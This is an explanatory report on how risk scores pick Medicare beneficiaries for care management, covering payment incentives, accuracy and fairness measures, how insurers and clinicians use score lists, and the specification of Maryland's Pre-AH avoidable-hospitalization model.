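# Risk Scores for Selecting Medicare Beneficiaries for Care Management: Accuracy, Fairness and Use

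## Medicare, care management and what a risk score is for

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. Medicare had 69.3 million beneficiaries and spent just over $1.2 trillion in 2025, according to CMS's *Trustees Report & Trust Funds*.

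Some of these beneficiaries receive care management, such as calls from a nurse between appointments, home visits, medicine reviews and help with social services. Places are limited, so the organisations that offer it often rank people by risk score and start with those who score highest. A risk score is a number from a statistical model that predicts a future outcome, such as a hospital stay or next year's cost. Judging a score means asking whether it predicts that outcome. Even if it does, the outcome may not be a fair stand-in for needing help, and the people with the highest scores may not do better with a care manager than without one.

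### Who gains from an avoided hospital stay

In Traditional Medicare the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, with a separate payment for most services. In Medicare Advantage a private plan receives a monthly payment for each member and arranges that member's care. Many people in Traditional Medicare also belong to an accountable care organization (ACO), a group of providers that shares savings or losses on the total cost of an assigned group of patients.

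The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, counted 63.9 million people with both hospital cover (Part A) and medical cover (Part B) in 2026. Of these, 56% were in Medicare Advantage or another private plan, 20% in accountable care organizations (ACOs) in the Medicare Shared Savings Program, 4% in other ACOs or similar arrangements, and 21% in Traditional Medicare alone, according to MedPAC's *Alternative payment models* (2026). MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage* (2026) puts Medicare Advantage membership at 35.5 million in February. The Shared Savings Program has 511 ACOs serving 12.6 million people, the most in its history, according to CMS's *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights* (2026).

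If a nurse's phone call keeps a man with heart failure out of hospital and he is in Traditional Medicare alone, most of the saving goes to the government. The hospital loses a payment, and the practice that employs the nurse gets none of the saving. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) describes the general problem that paying for each service rewards providers for doing more.

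A practice in an ACO has a financial stake in what Medicare spends on its patients. CMS assigns each patient to the ACO whose clinicians gave them the most primary care, adds up a year of Part A and Part B spending for the whole assigned group, and compares the total with a target. An ACO that comes in below its target can earn a bonus. About 76% of Shared Savings ACOs can also owe money when spending exceeds the target, according to CMS's *Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026), and the programme's ACOs earned $4.1 billion in shared savings for 2024. The incentive for any one clinician may still be weak, because Medicare continues to pay for each service and, as MedPAC notes, specialists usually get a smaller share of the bonus than primary care clinicians. Maryland has a stronger version, which holds each hospital responsible for all Part A and Part B spending in its market, so hospitals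 also have a reason to prevent admissions.

A Medicare Advantage plan gains most directly from keeping the man out of hospital, because its monthly payment for him is the same whether or not he is admitted. Some plans pass part of this risk to physician groups, which then share in savings and pay penalties when costs exceed a benchmark. *Health Outcomes of Socially Vulnerable Populations in Different Medicare Payment Arrangements* (Cohen, Catlett and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.7 million patients of 16 such groups in 2019. Patients in the risk-bearing arrangements had 13.5% to 16.6% fewer acute admissions than patients in Traditional Medicare. The gap was only 3.5% when they were compared with Medicare Advantage patients whose doctors bore no such risk, so something other than the doctors' risk probably explains most of the difference from Traditional Medicare. The study was observational,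 and several of its authors work for Optum Health, which takes part in Medicare Advantage, or for an association of physician groups.

People in any of these arrangements may be dually eligible, meaning enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid. Medicaid is the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, and researchers often use dual eligibility as a marker of low income. Nearly 12.5 million people were dually eligible in fiscal 2025, according to CMS's *Medicare-Medicaid Coordination Office Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). They accounted for 19% of Medicare's enrollees and 35% of its spending. For 72% of them, Medicaid covers its full range of services, including long-term care. The other 28% get help only with Medicare's premiums and, in most cases, its patient charges. Because the two programmes pay for different services, one can save money as a result of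 the other's spending. For example, Medicaid may pay for support at home that prevents a hospital stay, while the saving goes to Medicare, which would have paid for the stay.

### What a care manager does, and why places are scarce

Care management begins with an assessment. *Managing high-risk patients* describes the process at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, where the case manager and the patient's primary care doctor first place the patient in one of three priority levels. A fuller assessment follows within three months, and the case manager uses it to write a care plan with the doctor and the clinical team. After that, much of the job is obtaining services and coordinating the people who provide them. A typical caseload at the hospital includes 75 patients at the highest priority level.

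Care management can look quite modest to a patient. Fortune (2024) described a 73-year-old woman in Kansas with depression, fibromyalgia and hypertension. An assistant counsels her on her anxiety and her other conditions. She credited the talks with keeping her out of hospital, though one patient's history cannot show whether she would have been admitted without them. Medicare has paid doctors for such work since 2015 under the name Chronic Care Management. At least two-thirds of enrollees are eligible because they have two or more chronic conditions. The family doctors' association AAFP (2026) says only about 4% of the 22.5 million who qualify receive it, and blames the patient charge, which it is campaigning to end.

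More intensive programmes reach their staffing limits sooner. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two programmes at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system with a Medicare ACO. The older one, begun in 2013, gave each patient a nurse and a social worker, who made contact three times a month for an average of 160 days. Each care manager had main responsibility for 20 to 25 patients and a secondary role for another 40 to 50. The newer one, begun in 2018, used a single nurse based in the primary care clinic, cut contact to once a month and raised the caseload to 75. With 40 nurses, it could serve about 3,000 people at a time.

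Cost also limits how many patients can receive care management. *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management* reports that it can cost more than $5,000 per patient per year, and that programmes typically enrol 1% to 3% of the patients they target. Average Medicare spending was $17,234 per beneficiary in 2023, according to MedPAC's *Medicare beneficiary demographics* (2026). Providing care management to every beneficiary at $5,000 each would add nearly 30% to that spending, before any savings.

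### How unevenly spending and hospital stays fall

Most beneficiaries cost little in a given year, so care management would save little on them. In Traditional Medicare in 2023, the costliest 1% of people accounted for 17% of spending, the costliest 5% for 45%, the costliest quarter for 84%, and the cheapest half for 4%. These figures come from MedPAC's *National health care and Medicare spending* (2026), which also reports that costly people tend to be those with several chronic conditions, in hospital, disabled or with kidney failure, dually eligible, or in the last year of life. Spending also closely tracks how people rate their own health. Across all of Medicare, those who rated their health excellent or very good cost $10,526 on average in 2023, and those who rated it poor cost $49,527.

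Most people in Traditional Medicare also have no hospital stay in a given year. MedPAC's *Dually eligible beneficiaries* (2026) reports that 13.8% of those without Medicaid had inpatient care in 2023, against 20.8% of those with it, the dually eligible. (Both figures leave out people without Medicare drug cover.) Yet 11.7% of the dually eligible had no bill from a doctor or similar provider all year, compared with 3.3% of the others. This is a problem for a model that learns from bills, because the group more likely to be hospitalized also has a larger share of people with no outpatient doctor's care on record.

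All these rankings describe a past year, but a programme has to choose people before their costs occur. Someone who was expensive last year because of a hip replacement may cost very little next year.

### Paying plans and choosing patients

Medicare uses its best-known risk score, the CMS-HCC score, to set payments to plans, not to pick people for extra care. The score predicts spending from age, sex and diagnoses, and Medicare pays plans more each month for members with higher predicted spending and less for the rest. Medicare also uses risk scores to adjust the spending targets of ACOs, within limits.

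For payment, a score has to be right on average. If it predicts $3,000 too much for one member and $3,000 too little for another, the plan still receives the correct total. But if the errors are mostly in one direction, the total is wrong. Plans record more diagnoses for their members than the same people would have in Traditional Medicare, and they tend to attract members who cost less than their scores predict. MedPAC names these as the key reasons Medicare will spend an estimated 14% more (about $76 billion) on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in Traditional Medicare.

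Choosing people for care management differs from setting payments because errors in individual scores do not cancel out. A woman whose score is too low gets no call, and her neighbour's overly high score does not make up for that. The absolute level of the scores hardly matters if the programme fills its places from the highest score down, since doubling every score would leave the list unchanged. A score that works well for payment, and that the organisation already has, may therefore be a poor guide to whom a nurse should phone.

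### From a bill to a phone call

Ruth, an invented patient, is 78, has heart failure and diabetes, and belongs to an ACO that works much as UW Health's did. Each of her visits, tests and hospital stays produces a claim, the bill that a provider sends to Medicare, with dates, diagnosis codes, procedures and amounts. Her claims for the past year include two emergency visits, but they don't record that she has stopped driving. UW Health combined its claims with electronic health records, which added blood pressure, laboratory results and missed appointments.

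To build the model, its developers chose a label, the outcome it would predict, and fitted the model to past patients whose outcomes they already knew. UW Health's label was hospital admission or death within six months. Other developers use the next year's cost or an avoidable hospital event, meaning a stay or emergency visit for a condition that timely outpatient care can often keep under control. The label affects which patients get the highest scores, and it can introduce racial bias if it is a worse proxy for need in one group than in another. This error is known as label bias.

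Each month the model turns Ruth's record into a score, which this month is 18%. UW Health counted anything above 13% as high risk, so she goes on the list. An organisation can also set the threshold by its capacity, for example by taking the 300 people with the highest scores.

After the model scored patients, a nurse or social worker in UW Health's older programme screened each candidate with an assessment tool. Primary care doctors could also refer patients the model had ranked low. For the newer programme, UW Health planned to find 80% of patients through monthly scoring and 20% through doctors. By then the scoring also included an estimate of how much care management would lower a patient's Medicare payments, and the programme deliberately took moderate-risk patients as well. Of the enrolled patients Smith and colleagues analysed, 58% were above the 13% threshold.

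Someone then has to reach Ruth, who may not answer a call from an unknown number or may say she is managing fine. If she accepts, the nurse completes a full assessment within 30 days and agrees on goals with her within 60. People drop out at each of these steps, so those who end up with a care manager can differ considerably from those with the highest scores.

### Measuring a score: a worked example

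A hypothetical programme is responsible for 10,000 people, of whom 500 will have an avoidable hospital stay in the coming year if nobody intervenes, a base rate of 5%. It gives its 300 places to the people with the highest scores, 90 of whom are among the 500.

Of the 300 people selected, 90 (30%) are true cases, six times the base rate. Random selection would have found about 15. But the programme did not flag 410 of the 500 people who go on to have the outcome, so its false negative rate, the share of such people it misses, is 82%. Some of these misses are due to limited capacity, since even a perfect score would miss 200 people (40%) with only 300 places. These figures also measure only risk, not the benefit of the programme, which is how many of the 90 people's stays a care manager could prevent.

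The concentration curve extends the same count down the whole list. It plots the share of all avoidable stays that falls among the highest-scored people, as the group grows from nobody to everybody. Here are some points on an invented curve that fits the example:

| Highest-scored people | Share of the population | Avoidable stays among them | Share of all 500 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 90 | 18% |
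| 1,000 | 10% | 200 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 290 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 430 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

A useless score would give a straight diagonal, with 3% of the stays in the top 3% of people. The table also shows that expanding the programme to 1,000 places would find 200 of the cases instead of 90, but the share of its patients who are cases would fall from nearly one in three to one in five.

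The c-statistic measures how well the score ranks people. Pairing each of the 500 people who will have a stay with each of the 9,500 who will not makes 4.75 million pairs, and the c-statistic is the share in which the first person has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table above gives about 0.77 if people in the same band are treated as tied and each tie counts as half. The same score has a false negative rate of 82%, even though 0.77 may sound respectable. Most of the pairs involve two people who are nowhere near the top 300, so much of the c-statistic reflects how well the score sorts people whom the programme was never going to call.

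A model is well calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome as often as the score implies. Suppose the model gave each of the 300 people on the list a risk of 30%. It would have predicted 90 stays, which is how many they had. If it had given each of them 45%, it would have predicted 135 stays and been badly calibrated, even though the same 300 people would still be on the list.

When calibration differs between groups, it affects who gets a place. If 100 of the 300 people are dually eligible and have 36 of the stays, while the other 200 have 54, the true rate is 36% among the dually eligible and 27% among the rest, even though all 300 have a score of 30%. If the same gap continues further down the list, a dually eligible person just below the cut-off is at higher risk than some of the people just above it but is not offered a place.

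## How insurers, physician groups and clinics turn scores into enrolment

### An insurer's lists in Michigan

In 2014 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan launched the High-Intensity Care Model, a care management programme for members of its Medicare Advantage plans who had several chronic conditions. The insurer decided who was eligible by running an algorithm on its claims. It then sent lists of high-need members to six physician organizations, which represent doctors' practices and help them run insurers' programmes. About 1,500 people enrolled at first.

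In *Socially situated risk*, Nong and Adler-Milstein (2021) asked physician organizations what they did with such lists. Between December 2017 and May 2018 they interviewed 19 administrators at 13 organizations, including all six in the Michigan programme and seven that worked with other insurers' programmes. The interviews did not compare insurers' methods, so the complaints concern claims-based lists in general, not only the Blue Cross list.

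A list usually went from the insurer to the physician organization and then to a practice, where a care manager or doctor contacted the patients. Before anyone called them, staff reviewed and corrected the list and passed it to whoever handled enrolment. Administrators found this inefficient, but they thought the lists contained too many errors to use without review.

Some people on the lists did not seem to need help. One administrator described calling patients and finding them on the golf course. The scores relied on quarterly claims that arrived late, so a patient with one expensive hospital stay could qualify months after recovering. Another administrator said the quarterly schedule meant "we're always late", but had no complaint about the algorithm's predictions.

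Other patients whom doctors considered high-need were missing from the lists. Claims did not show that someone had lost a caregiver or had no transport. Ruth's claims, for example, would not show that she has stopped driving. Claims also did not show whether an expensive patient had strong family support and so might be managing well. When one programme began, doctors had no way to add patients to the list. Administrators worried that they would lose the doctors' cooperation, which enrolment depended on.

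Some organizations made their own scores from electronic health records and real-time hospital feeds of admissions, discharges and transfers. Many could not get these scores into the insurer's calculation, so they asked for the doctor's opinion as a second step. A doctor who knew that a low-ranked patient had just lost a spouse could then move that patient up. Nong and Adler-Milstein found no resistance to scoring itself, and most of the organizations and practices already used at least one algorithm of their own.

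These accounts reflect administrators' perceptions. The study did not follow patients to see whether those the doctors wanted to add fared worse than those on the list, and the golfers may still have had a high risk of a hospital stay. It also does not report how many people were listed, so the acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the 1,500 who enrolled.

### What Medicare has asked of practices

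Medicare has encouraged scoring in Traditional Medicare by making it a condition of extra payments to primary care practices. In 2012 CMS launched the Comprehensive Primary Care initiative with 39 commercial and state health plans. The initiative paid 497 practices monthly care management fees and required them to offer "risk-stratified care management", according to *Using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) to produce actionable findings*. Risk stratification means sorting all of a practice's patients into levels of risk. Ross, Sachdeva and colleagues (2017) report in *Perceptions of Risk Stratification Workflows in Primary Care* that only 14% of the 500 practices in one CMS initiative had any substantial experience with risk stratification.

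The next version, Comprehensive Primary Care Plus (CPC+), began in 2017 and had two tracks, the second more demanding. CMS's *CPC+ Care Delivery Requirements Crosswalk* (2019) sets out how the rules changed. In their first year, Track 2 practices had to score every patient with an algorithm and then let the care team adjust the result. In the second year, the same two steps applied to both tracks, and practices had to consider social needs and behavioural diagnoses as well as medical need. For 2019, CMS reduced these rules to one line requiring practices to ensure that all their patients were risk-stratified. It also wanted care management to go to patients with complex needs who were "likely to benefit", but the requirements include no method for identifying them.

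CMS left practices to choose the algorithm. It used its own CMS-HCC score for a different purpose, which was to set the monthly fee for each patient. CMS's *CPC Plus Payment Methodology CY2021* gives the amounts:

| Patient's CMS-HCC score compared with others in the region | Track 1 fee per month | Track 2 fee per month |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $6 | $9 |
| Second quarter | $8 | $11 |
| Third quarter | $16 | $19 |
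| 75th to 90th percentile | $30 | $33 |
| Top tenth | $30 | $100 |

Track 2 also paid $100 a month for any patient with a dementia diagnosis, regardless of score. CMS expected a typical practice to have about 700 Medicare patients. If their scores were distributed like the region's, a Track 2 practice would receive $17,290 a month, including $7,000 for the 70 patients in the top tenth, before any extra payments under the dementia rule. The practice did not have to enrol those 70. It could spend the money on staff and choose patients by its own ranking, so it might receive $100 a month for someone it considered low-risk and $9 for someone it called every week.

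The fees also relied on much older information than the Michigan lists. CMS took 16 to 18 months after a year ended to produce final scores from that year's diagnoses, and then used those scores for another year. The fee for June 2021 therefore reflected diagnoses made in 2018. Most people who had joined Medicare too recently to have a score went into the lowest tier, however ill they were. Such delays matter less for setting a payment than they would for deciding whom to call this month.

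A later CMS model, Primary Care First, still required risk-stratified care management but let practices use their own approaches, according to CMS's *It Is Not Too Late To Apply* (2021). Maryland helped its practices with selection more than most of these programmes did, by giving them a score for avoidable hospital events.

In 2026, a practice must risk-stratify its patient population to bill the Advanced Primary Care Management codes, which Medicare introduced in 2025. The codes bundle several older services, including Chronic Care Management, according to AAFP's *Using advanced primary care management services codes G0556, G0557 and G0558*. The practice must also belong to an ACO in the Shared Savings Program or in a separate Medicare model called ACO REACH, or report a set of primary care quality measures, AAFP notes. Rural health clinics that bill the codes must also risk-stratify their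 patients, according to the National Association of Rural Health Clinics' *Summary of CY26 CMS Final Rules for RHCs*.

Medicare's monthly payments for advanced primary care management do not depend on a risk score. AAFP's *2025 coding payment update* lists average monthly amounts of $15 for a patient with no more than one chronic condition, $50 for a patient with two or more, and $110 for a patient with two or more who is also a Qualified Medicare Beneficiary. Qualified Medicare Beneficiaries have low incomes, and Medicaid covers their Medicare premiums and patient charges. Low income therefore raises the payment directly, whereas CPC+ placed dually eligible people in tiers by the same score thresholds as everyone else. Since January 2026, practices have also been able to bill add-on codes for behavioural health, according to CMS's *Advanced Primary Care Management Services*.

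Outsiders cannot easily check how practices score patients. By billing the codes, a clinician attests that the practice meets the requirements, and CMS does not expect practices to document practice-level requirements in each patient's record, according to its *Advanced Primary Care Management (APCM) Services FAQ*. Researchers can tell from Medicare claims who received the service, but not where the practice had ranked those patients or whether the ranking affected who was enrolled.

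ACOs and hospitals have chosen patients in several ways. *Managing high-risk patients* reports that Massachusetts General Hospital combined patients' past costs with their CMS-HCC scores in an earlier Medicare demonstration for high-cost beneficiaries. UW Health's ACO came to use its own estimate of who would benefit. ACO REACH has fixed criteria for "high need" patients, and these can exclude people whom a specialised practice already treats as frail. *Prevalence of Independence at Home–Qualifying Beneficiaries in Traditional Medicare, 2014-2021* reports that only 50% to 60% of patients in a typical home-based primary care practice met either these criteria or those of a similar Medicare programme for care at home.

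### How Medicare Advantage plans choose

Medicare Advantage plans have more freedom than practices in these federal models, and less of what they do is public. The broadest recent account is *Perspectives on Health-Related Social Needs for Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*, by Jones, Daus and colleagues (2026). From March 2023 to June 2024, they interviewed 18 representatives of 14 Medicare Advantage organizations, which together held more than 62% of the market, and five people from companies that manage care after a hospital stay. The interviews covered social needs, such as food, housing and transport, among members receiving home health care.

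The plans looked for these needs in different ways. Some asked about them in an assessment when a member enrolled, some relied on community health workers, and others asked during case management aimed at "high utilizers", the members who use the most care. The last approach can miss people who cannot get to a doctor, because they may use very little care and so never be asked.

Representatives' reasons for offering help also varied, from their organization's mission and members' needs to standing out from other plans and keeping members. Staffing and cost limited what they did. Case managers also need something to offer when they find a need. Since 2020, plans have been allowed to give chronically ill members non-medical benefits such as home-delivered meals and pest control, but Jones and colleagues report that only 12% of plans offer benefits under this rule in 2026, down from 16% in 2025.

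Screening for social needs can add information that claims lack, but it may not shorten the list of candidates much. *Burden Of Health-Related Social Needs* (2023) examined 61,779 members of a large national plan in 2019 and found that 80% of the dually eligible reported at least one social need. A plan with places for 3% of its members would still have to decide which of them to call first.

The interviews by Jones and colleagues describe what plan representatives say their organizations do and were not designed to test any algorithm. Published accounts of two programmes give more detail about selection. One programme, for members in Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, looked for people who self-identified as Black or Hispanic and had type 2 diabetes or hypertension. It then applied a proprietary score that combined seven predictive models, covering risks such as falls, drug safety problems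 and avoidable emergency visits. *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* gives the cut-off as above 78%, which the programme based on members' risk, their potential benefit and the capacity of its care managers. Whether a member qualified could therefore depend partly on how many care managers the programme had that year.

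The other programme served a Florida plan with 61,804 members in November 2015. *Mobile Integrated Healthcare Intervention and Impact Analysis with a Medicare Advantage Population* describes "internal and external proprietary predictive models" that used paid claims to identify high-risk members. Descriptions like these cover the input data and roughly what the output is for, but an outsider would need the model's formula or the scores of everyone in the plan to work out who just missed the cut-off or why.

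### When clinicians and scores disagree

The Michigan administrators trusted doctors' judgement over the algorithm, and many primary care staff elsewhere seem to do the same. Ross and colleagues surveyed 100 people at 37 practices in the Comprehensive Primary Care initiative, and 83% said that clinicians at their practice either adjusted a computer's score or assigned the risk level themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, respondents whose practices relied on a computer alone rated their process at 4.9 on average, and those whose practices relied on human judgement alone rated theirs 1.6 points higher.

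*Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (Dorr, Ross and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that confidence was deserved in six Oregon practices from the same research project. It compared the practices' own ratings of 40,342 patients with CMS-HCC scores that the researchers calculated from the practices' records. The researchers set the cut-offs to make the two top tiers similar in size. Each held roughly 6,770 people, but only 2,613 were in both, so about six in ten of the people in each top tier were not in the other.

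The researchers had reliable records of later hospital stays and costs for 3,381 Medicare patients, 12% of them dually eligible. In the following year, 14% had a hospital stay. The practices' top tier missed 74% of those patients, and the CMS-HCC top tier missed 64%. Of the patients in the practices' top tier, 24% had a stay, compared with 34% of those in the CMS-HCC top tier. The CMS-HCC score also predicted spending above $30,000 better, but the two methods predicted repeated emergency visits about equally well.

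Results differed according to how a practice made its ratings:

| How the practice rated patients | Practices | Patients | Hospitalized patients missed by the practice's rating | Hospitalized patients missed by the CMS-HCC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm adjusted by clinicians or staff | 4 | 2,088 | 64% | 56% |
| Algorithm alone | 1 | 934 | 90% | 84% |
| Clinicians' intuition alone | 1 | 359 | 87% | 70% |

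Dorr and colleagues conclude that human adjustment improves prediction, but the evidence is fairly weak. Only one practice used intuition alone and only one used an algorithm alone. The CMS-HCC score also performed very differently across the groups of practices, so their patients probably differed. For hospital stays, the adjusted ratings fell about as far short of the CMS-HCC score as the unadjusted algorithm did, though they compared better for emergency visits and spending. A better test would compare the algorithm's ratings of the same patients before and after clinicians changed them.

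The intuition result is more striking because people in the survey trusted unaided judgement most. But it comes from a single practice, which would have had about 50 hospitalized patients if its hospitalization rate was close to the average.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the practices, because they were trying to help the patients they rated as high-risk. If a care manager kept one of those patients out of hospital, the study would have counted a good choice as a false alarm. The size of this effect is unknown, and it would also have affected the CMS-HCC score for patients on both lists.

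A doctor who chooses a recently widowed patient may not be trying to predict a hospital stay. European studies have handled this in opposite ways. In Germany, *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction* (Freund, Gondan and colleagues, 2013) judged both doctors' choices and a model's choices by later hospital stays and deaths. In Italy, *Identifying High-Cost, High-Risk Patients Using Administrative Databases in Tuscany, Italy* (Bellini, Barletta and colleagues, 2017) treated family doctors' lists as the gold standard and counted the algorithm as wrong where it differed. The same algorithm output could do well on the first test and badly on the second, so it is risky to quote an "accuracy" figure for this kind of selection without saying what it was measured against.

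Doctors' choices can also be unfair. Shadmi and Freund (2013), in *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions*, point out that referral depends on how attentive a doctor is and how well the doctor knows the patient, while prediction models often depend on the patient's past use of care. Both probably favour people who see a doctor regularly. Adding a doctor's review to a claims-based score may therefore do little for patients who have few claims and whose doctors don't know them well.

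### From the list to an enrolled patient

After a programme selects patients, it still has to reach them. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, 68% of respondents strongly agreed that their practice selected appropriate patients for care management, but only 46% strongly agreed that their process reached the appropriate patients, the lowest figure for any statement about care management. The Florida plan's programme tried to contact people by post, telephone and email, and enrolled those who consented. Practices also need a patient's consent before they can provide Chronic Care Management. The roughly 96% of eligible people who do not receive that service include people who refused it and people who were never asked.

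To show where people drop out, a programme would have to publish how many people it flagged, how many it reached, how many accepted and how many were still taking part some months later, with each figure broken down by group. The studies here report much less. The Michigan study gives an enrolment figure but not the number of people on the lists, and neither the Oregon comparison nor the survey of practices reports separate results by race, language or income.

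The missing figures could matter a good deal. Suppose the hypothetical programme from the previous section has its list of 300 people, 100 of them dually eligible. Its nurses reach 60 of those 100 and 160 of the other 200, perhaps because the dually eligible change their phone numbers more often or because the nurses speak only English. If half of the people in each group then accept, the programme enrols 30 dually eligible people and 80 others. The dually eligible made up a third of the list but make up only 27% of those enrolled. An audit of the score alone would find nothing wrong, and an audit of enrolment alone might blame the score. (These rates are invented, and the real gap could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.)

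Enrolment records also usually begin with the people who were flagged, so they can show that a nurse failed to reach someone on the list, but not that someone with greater needs was left off it. Finding those omissions requires scores and later outcomes for everyone the programme could have chosen. Even the Oregon study, which began with ratings for whole practices, had reliable outcomes for only 8% of the patients. It lost most of the others because they changed insurer or practice, or because outcome data were not available.

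## Maryland's avoidable-hospitalization score, step by step

Maryland's score has public documentation, unlike the proprietary scores that some Medicare Advantage plans use. The Hilltop Institute, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, built the Pre-AH model with the state's health department to predict avoidable hospital events. Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues (2026) set out the model's inputs, equation, weights and monthly results in *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models*.

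### Who gets a score

The first scores went out in the autumn of 2019 to practices in the Maryland Primary Care Program. This is a voluntary scheme that gives practices money and support to manage chronic disease and prevent unneeded hospital use. The score then covered eleven conditions, according to the Hilltop Institute's *Likelihood of Avoidable Hospital Events Frequently Asked Questions* (2019). Hilltop later extended it to three other groups:

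| Group | People in January 2026 | First scores |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare, patients of Primary Care Program practices | about 350,000 | autumn 2019 |
| Traditional Medicare, other Maryland residents | about 350,000 | January 2025 |
| Medicaid managed care | about 1.4 million | May 2021 |
| Other Medicaid with full benefits | about 40,000 | January 2025 |

Members of Medicare Advantage plans get no score, according to the Maryland Department of Health's *Prediction Tools Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Dually eligible people in Traditional Medicare do get one, but it uses only their Medicare claims, so the model has no data on a home helper paid for by Medicaid.

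Each group has its own weights. An asthma diagnosis multiplies the odds of an avoidable event by 2.68 in Medicaid managed care but by only 1.11 in the Primary Care Program. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Researchers Study Adaptability of the Hilltop Pre-AH Model* (2024) reports that the Medicare weights gave poor predictions for Medicaid patients. An organisation that buys a score fitted to other patients could have the same problem.

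Hilltop also runs two companion models. One predicts severe complications of type 2 diabetes, and the other predicts death within six months, to help practices decide when to discuss hospice care.

### The event it predicts

The label is whether a person has at least one avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit in the following month. Hilltop takes the list of conditions, which now has ten entries, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Four concern diabetes: short-term complications, long-term complications, uncontrolled diabetes, and amputation of a leg or foot. The others are heart failure, hypertension, pneumonia caught outside hospital, urinary tract infection, asthma in younger adults, and asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in older adults.

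In July 2022, urinary tract infections made up 25% of the avoidable events among Primary Care Program patients, asthma and COPD in older adults 18%, and the four diabetes categories together 12%. The model counts every avoidable event equally, so an emergency visit for a urinary tract infection that ends with a prescription counts as much as a week in hospital with heart failure. It does not count hip fractures.

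The federal agency's indicators are meant as a rough check on whether a community has good access to outpatient care. A high rate of these events suggests a problem with local care, but it doesn't mean a nurse could have prevented a given one.

### What goes into the score

Staff at the Hilltop Institute screened more than 3,300 articles, selected 211 and drew from them a pool of 204 risk factors. They could instead have let a program search every diagnosis code for patterns, but the institute's *How We Developed the Hilltop Pre-AH Model™* explains that they wanted care providers to know why a patient was high-risk, which a black-box method would have made difficult.

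The inputs are of five types:

- **Conditions**, such as heart failure or diabetes, taken from diagnosis codes on claims.
- **Prescriptions**, such as insulin or oral steroids.
- **Use of care**, such as the number of emergency visits in the past six months.
- **Demographics**, including age, sex, race and dual eligibility.
- **Neighbourhood**, including a national deprivation ranking and whether the county is short of primary care doctors.

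Most claims-based inputs cover the previous 12 months, and some cover the previous two years. Each time Hilltop retrains the model, a statistical procedure drops inputs that add nothing significant. The main version for the Primary Care Program kept 73 inputs in January 2026.

### From inputs to a probability

The model divides each person's record into months and uses one month's inputs to predict whether an avoidable event happens in the next. Hilltop has three years of claims, which gives up to 35 usable months per person, because nobody yet knows the outcome that follows the latest month. The equation is:

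log [ pᵢ(t) / (1 − pᵢ(t)) ] = φ(t) + βXᵢ(t − 1) + ΩVᵢ

- *i* is the patient.
- *t* is the number of months the patient has been at risk, counted from the start of the data or from the start of coverage if that came later.
- *pᵢ(t)* is the probability that patient *i* has an avoidable event in month *t*.
- *φ(t)* is a function of the time at risk.
- *Xᵢ(t − 1)* is the list of the patient's changeable inputs, such as recent emergency visits, as they stood a month earlier.
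- *Vᵢ* is the list of inputs that stay fixed.
- *β* and *Ω* are the weights on those two lists, which Hilltop estimates from past data.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event, so the model is a logistic regression. It is also a discrete-time survival model because it estimates the chance of an event month by month. The inputs come from the month before because some of them overlap with the label. If the count of hospital stays included the stay being predicted, the model would seem far more accurate than it was.

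Hilltop fits the weights to 80% of the data every quarter and keeps the other 20% for testing. Every month it applies the latest weights to each patient's newest inputs to produce a score.

Goetschius and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a made-up model with only three inputs. Asthma has a weight of 0.1, each dollar of median income in the patient's ZIP code −0.00001, and each year of age 0.02. For a 66-year-old with asthma in an area with a median income of $55,000, the sum is 0.1 − 0.55 + 1.32 = 0.87. Converting that from log odds to a probability gives a risk of 70.47%. If the same person has just joined Medicare and has too few claims to show the asthma, the sum is 0.77 and the risk is 68.35%.

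Real scores are far lower. In December 2025, the average score in the Primary Care Program was 0.45%, and 26,444 of 340,465 patients (about 8%) had a monthly risk above 1%.

### When the record is incomplete

To reduce the error in the asthma example, Hilltop fits four versions of the model and scores each patient with the one that suits the available data:

| | Neighbourhood known | Neighbourhood unknown |
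|---|---|---|
| At least 12 months of claims | Claims, neighbourhood and demographics | Claims and demographics |
| Under 12 months of claims | Neighbourhood and demographics | Demographics only |

People without neighbourhood data seem mostly to be those whose address is a post office box. Hilltop trains all four versions on the same complete records but leaves out some of the inputs, so that the remaining inputs can partly make up for the missing ones. For example, if women have more chronic conditions than men, being female gets a larger weight in the versions that cannot use diagnoses.

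The method treats newcomers better than CPC+ did, which put most of them in its lowest fee tier. But if a woman has 11 months of claims and three recent hospital stays, her score ignores all three stays. A month later the score includes them and may jump, even though her health has not changed. The versions for newcomers are also trained only on people with at least a year of claims, who may differ from newcomers in other ways.

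### What raises a score

An odds ratio is the number by which an input multiplies the odds of an event when everything else in the model stays the same. These are the ten largest in the main Primary Care Program version of January 2026:

| Input | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Last hospital stay ended in a discharge coded "other" | 1.810 |
| Heart failure and related heart disease | 1.504 |
| Each avoidable hospitalization in the past year | 1.465 |
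| Primary care spread over many providers (index from 0 to 1) | 1.447 |
| COPD or bronchiectasis | 1.445 |
| Hypertension | 1.414 |
| Retinopathy (damage to the retina) | 1.384 |
| Intellectual disability and related conditions | 1.371 |
| First joined Medicare for a reason other than age | 1.355 |
| Urinary tract infection | 1.345 |

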